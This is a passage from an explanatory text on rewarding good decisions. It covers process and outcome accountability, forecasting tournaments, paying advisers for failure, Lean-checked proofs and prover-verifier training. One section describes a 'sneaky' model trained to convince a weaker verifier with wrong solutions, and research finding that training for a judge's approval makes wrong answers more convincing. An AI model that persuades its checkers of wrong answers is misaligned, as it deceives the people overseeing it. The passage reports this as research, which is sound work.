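The customers' agents in those simulated markets paid for bad work because they looked at prices and ignored what the sellers stood to gain. An observer who wants to reward good decisions can do better, depending on what she can see. Hiding an expert's action, penalising wrong answers, checking whether a question was answerable and asking authors for a video each address one problem. Three broader remedies are to hold people accountable for their decisions, to change the consequences they face for failure, and to check the work itself.

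| Remedy | What the observer must see | What it can achieve | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering for the process | The reasons and method, and whether they are sound | More careful thought, and reasons that others can use | People follow accepted procedure for show |
| Answering for the outcome | Many clear results, soon enough to learn from | Better accuracy over time | People pick easy targets or get lucky |
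| Payment after failure | Whether a risky project failed | Less excessive caution | People propose bad projects or stop trying |
| Checking the work | The work itself, in a form the checker can follow | A reliable answer from anyone | The claim that passes may not be the one that matters |

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Under *process accountability*, people answer for how they reached a decision, regardless of the result. Under *outcome accountability*, they answer only for the result. In the catalogue example, a board concerned with process would ask the marketing manager how she chose her customers. A board concerned with outcomes would look at sales, so she could use her nine-month rule openly as long as it worked.

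*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on how people think when they must justify their judgements. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later explained the findings in an interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017). Most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone they respect, whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. It also helps if they think this person is well informed and cares about accuracy. They then look for objections that a reasonable critic might raise, which Tetlock calls *pre-emptive self-criticism*.

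People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and some move back once the audience has gone. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for reasons why they were right, which makes them more extreme and rigid. If they think the audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their views even more strongly or stop trying.

The marketing manager's board gets little benefit from her report because it hears from her only after she has decided, and she probably knows that it likes statistics. The board might improve her next decision by telling her in advance that someone whose preferences she doesn't know will question her about it. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising professionals also knew their audience. In a simulated meeting, being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to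 that audience rather than the most accurate.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that this carries over to organisations. Experimenters usually left participants unsure what a good procedure was, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually know which procedures their managers approve of, and can follow them without thinking. The experimenters may also have shown more respect to people they interviewed about their process than to people who only received a bonus for good results.

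People can also game outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe a bonus that the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which hurt the company as a whole. Forecasters could similarly choose easy questions or describe a miss as "almost right".

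*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau with simulated investments of other people's money. Participants who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer risky choices that were likely to benefit themselves at the investor's expense than those who expected to explain the outcome they were aiming for.

### Ten months of forecasts

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so people had little chance to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally. Everyone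 first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting.

Half of the process score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and including links to sources. The researchers didn't tell participants exactly which activities counted. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful participants' written reasons were and how well they applied what the course taught.

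As in the scoring rule for language models, the researchers squared the gap between each stated probability and what happened, then added the results for all possible answers. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving 50 percent to each side of a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table shows the error of each group's average forecast. The next column gives the probability someone would have to assign to the correct side of every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

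| Forecasters answered for | Error | Equivalent probability | Readers who changed their forecast after seeing the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

The process group was less accurate than both other groups, and its difference from the accuracy group was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Among individuals, the gap was smaller. People held accountable for process or accuracy did about equally well on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. People seem to have learned things from results that the course had not taught them.

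Forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were also more accurate, and this was equally true in all three groups. Yet the process group, which was rewarded for good process, was the least accurate. Perhaps careful people both follow guidelines and forecast well, and the reward made people follow the guidelines more without making them more accurate.

The process group's reasons were still useful. For every 1,000 times someone read one, the reader changed their forecast 106 times, compared with 82 for the accuracy group's reasons. About 85 percent of the changes were improvements for both groups, so the process group's reasons improved roughly 90 forecasts and the accuracy group's 70. Rewarding both process and accuracy lost little accuracy and kept most of the persuasiveness, so an organisation that needs people to share what they know may want to reward both.

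In a separate comparison, people who were accountable for their accuracy had an error of 0.282, and people who were not accountable for anything had an error of 0.411. This is weaker evidence that accountability reduces error. The researchers say they did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random, and they gave that group neither training nor feedback. The lack of feedback might explain the difference, but the lack of training probably doesn't, because another untrained group that was accountable for its accuracy had an error of 0.269.

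This tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well because a forecaster saw about three questions settled each month. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments, including this tournament, and found no clear overall difference between the two. Outcome accountability did better by about half a standard deviation on complex tasks, while process accountability did better by almost a full standard deviation on simple tasks. But only three of the tasks were simple, and results varied widely among both simple and complex tasks. The review also lists the same 422 participants for two unrelated experiments, probably by mistake.

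In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), de Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability, or having to justify how one reached a judgement, helped with simple judgements but not with complex ones. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no effect in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2023). A manager can't safely assume that asking for reasons will improve decisions.

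### Paying for failure

Judging people by outcomes can also make them too cautious, like the eminent experts who avoid recommending risks. A bonus for success can offset this. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that paying experts after a failure can encourage them just as much for less money.

In their model, an adviser privately learns how likely a risky project is to succeed, then recommends either the project or a safe option. Nobody, including the adviser, knows whether she is able, but able advisers receive more accurate information. The organisation carries out whatever she recommends. She has a personal stake in the project, so if she didn't care about her reputation, she would recommend exactly the projects that the organisation wants.

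In their numerical example, half of all advisers are able, and an adviser's confidence in a project is equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. The organisation gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, so it wants every project that is more likely to succeed than fail. If advisers recommend all of these, a success raises the estimated chance that the adviser is able from 50 to 56 percent, and a failure lowers it to 40 percent. Safe advice leaves it at 50 percent.

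The recommended projects succeed 62.5 percent of the time, so on average recommending one leaves an adviser's reputation at 50. But an adviser who is only 50 percent confident of success expects to end up at 48, because observers can't see her doubts and judge her result as if she had been as confident as the others. To avoid that loss, advisers in the example don't recommend any project with less than about a 52.5 percent chance of success.

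Suppose each percentage point of reputation is worth $1,000 to the adviser. The organisation must then add $2,000 to what she expects from recommending a project with an even chance of success. It can promise her $4,000 if the project succeeds or $4,000 if it fails, and either promise is worth $2,000 to her. But it must make the same promise to every adviser, and most of them are more confident than she is. Since 62.5 percent of recommended projects succeed, the success bonus costs an average of $2,500 per recommendation, while the failure payment costs only $1,500.

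In general, let *D* be the encouragement that an adviser with confidence *c* needs, and let *m* be the average confidence of everyone who recommends a project. The expected costs per recommendation are

$$\text{success bonus: } D\,\frac{m}{c}, \qquad \text{failure payment: } D\,\frac{1-m}{1-c}.$$

Because *m* is always above *c*, the bonus costs more than *D* and the failure payment costs less. The bonus goes mainly to confident advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway, while the failure payment goes more often to doubtful ones, whose decisions it is meant to change. This difference in cost doesn't depend on advisers disliking risk.

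The adviser still loses from failure under this payment. With the same values, a failed project costs her $40,000 through her personal stake and $10,000 in reputation, and she gets $4,000 back. The organisation also does best to remove only part of her caution. A project with an even chance of success is worth nothing to it on average, so it loses little by missing a few projects near that point, while smaller payments save money on every failure. In the example, the best threshold is about 50.8 percent, and reaching it through failure payments costs 39 percent less than through success bonuses.

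Instead of paying cash, a firm could guarantee the adviser's job for a period or promise not to reduce her responsibilities if an approved project fails. It may not need to offer any compensation if it reviews projects first. In the example, the firm can drop the compensation if a reviewer stops about 7 percent of bad projects, or about 5 percent if outsiders never learn that the reviewer stopped them.

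The obvious way to abuse the payment is to recommend a project and then let it fail. Lukyanov and colleagues leave this out because in their model the adviser's later effort doesn't affect the result. With the figures above, she prefers success to failure by $96,000 without the payment and by $92,000 with it, so her motive to make the project work hardly changes. For an adviser with no personal stake, the difference would fall from $16,000 to $12,000. If the payment were more than $16,000, she would rather fail, and would recommend her worst projects. Lukyanov and colleagues also cite work by Chen showing that advisers who privately know how able they are may already take too many risks, in which case protecting them from failure would make the problem worse.

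An organisation could guard against abuse by paying only for failed decisions that were reasonable when they were made. It would then have to judge the adviser's reasoning, which would give her a reason to prepare another sixty-page report. The numbers come from an illustration, not from real firms, so we don't know how much excess caution such payments would remove in practice.

Making results a more accurate test of ability can increase caution, as it did for the surgeon whose patients tried harder because they trusted her. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) studies an expert whose certificate a client needs before starting a project. Suppose that half of all experts are able, and that a certified project is sound 90 percent of the time if the expert is able and 60 percent if not. A sound project succeeds half the time if the client makes little effort and 90 percent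 of the time if he works hard. Success raises the expert's reputation to 60 percent however hard the client worked. Failure lowers it to 44 percent if he made little effort, but to 29 percent if he worked hard.

If the expert worries enough about her future income, making it easier for the client to work hard can lead her to withhold certificates altogether. Reducing the fixed cost of starting a project doesn't have this effect, because the client works no harder than before.

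### Checking the work itself

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. To prove that 53 is the largest whole number that divides both 212 and 159, someone can show that it divides each of them exactly and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so it can't be larger than 53. The reader can check this without knowing who found the answer or how.

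Machine-checked proof does the same for arguments too long for most readers to follow. Someone writes the claim and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Huiberts reported that it had passed Lean's check. The conjecture held that on any polyhedron (a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions), the shortest route along the edges between two corners is never longer than some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions.

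A check of this kind can replace reputation. Suppose a referee expects 90 percent of such announcements from leading experts to be right, but only 5 percent of those from strangers. She would sensibly read an expert's proof and ignore a stranger's. Once both proofs have passed Lean, she can be almost certain that both are right, even though the stranger has no reputation. The check also stops the expert from using her reputation to get a mistaken proof accepted.

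The referee must still check that the formal statement is the intended one. The original Hirsch conjecture set a much tighter limit, the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, and Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010. If someone had entered that limit by mistake, Lean would have accepted a disproof that added nothing to what mathematicians knew. If the formal definition of an edge had left some edges out, corners could have seemed further apart than they are, and a worthless counterexample would have passed. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof, and confirm that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption.

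A machine check also does not show that the author understands the proof or that the theorem was worth proving. Most decisions have no formal statement to check. A program could verify that the marketing manager's software removes everyone who has bought nothing for nine months, but not that nine months is the right period.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

When no formal proof is available, developers can train a model to write solutions that a less capable checker can judge. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model (the prover) wrote solutions, and a much smaller one (the verifier) estimated whether each was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" one for convincing it with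 wrong solutions. The verifier trained on solutions from both, so it learned to catch increasingly subtle mistakes.

As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained versions. But that model also solved more problems than the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a *legibility tax*.

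Whether a more legible model is worth its lower accuracy depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a checker catches two of its ten mistakes and never rejects a right answer. The user ends up with 90 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A more legible model gets only 85 right, but the checker catches 12 of its 15 mistakes, so the user ends up with 85 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The legible model is better if an undetected mistake does more harm than a right answer does good.

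A 2026 proposal, the decoupled prover-verifier game, aims to reduce the tax by dividing the work. One model trains only to find correct answers, and another rewrites its solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them. A reader can use the rewritten solution to check whether the answer is right, but it may not show why the first model gave that answer, because the first model may have found it in a different way.

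Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win a judge's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues limited this danger by using problems with known answers, so the helpful prover got no reward for a convincing mistake. For questions without known answers, developers would have to hope that the model behaves as it did in training.

### When nobody can check in time

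A ten-year business strategy or a policy against a rare disaster produces no quick results and cannot be proved correct. A clean record is even weaker evidence for a disaster policy than it was for the fund managers who risked rare large losses. If a good policy keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 percent and a bad one at 2 percent, ten years without a disaster raise the probability that the policy is good from 50 to only 52.5 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 217 years without a disaster.

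Tetlock and Mellers list further reasons why real forecasts are hard to score. A correct warning can look wrong because people acted on it, which may have happened with the computer failures that experts predicted for the year 2000. An analyst who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the timing but closer to the truth than most experts. Nobody can test a forecast about a policy that the government rejects.

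Pressure after a disaster can change which mistakes people make without improving their judgement. Suppose analysts score countries on signs of a secret nuclear programme. Countries without a programme average 0 and those with one average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Analysts who raise the alarm when a score exceeds 1 miss 16 percent of the programmes and wrongly accuse 16 percent of the innocent countries. If their superiors punish only misses, the analysts may lower the threshold to 0. They will then miss only 2 percent of the programmes but accuse half of the innocent countries, although they are no better at telling the two groups apart.

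When a decision's results take years to appear, observers have to rely on other signs of its quality. One of the better signs is an adviser's record on questions that settle within a year or two, though it is only indirect evidence about decisions whose results take decades. Her reasons are better evidence if she gives them before the decision, to someone whose views she doesn't know. A board can also ask which events in the next year would show that a ten-year strategy is failing. Someone other than the strategy's author should choose those events, because the author has an incentive to pick ones she doesn't expect to happen.
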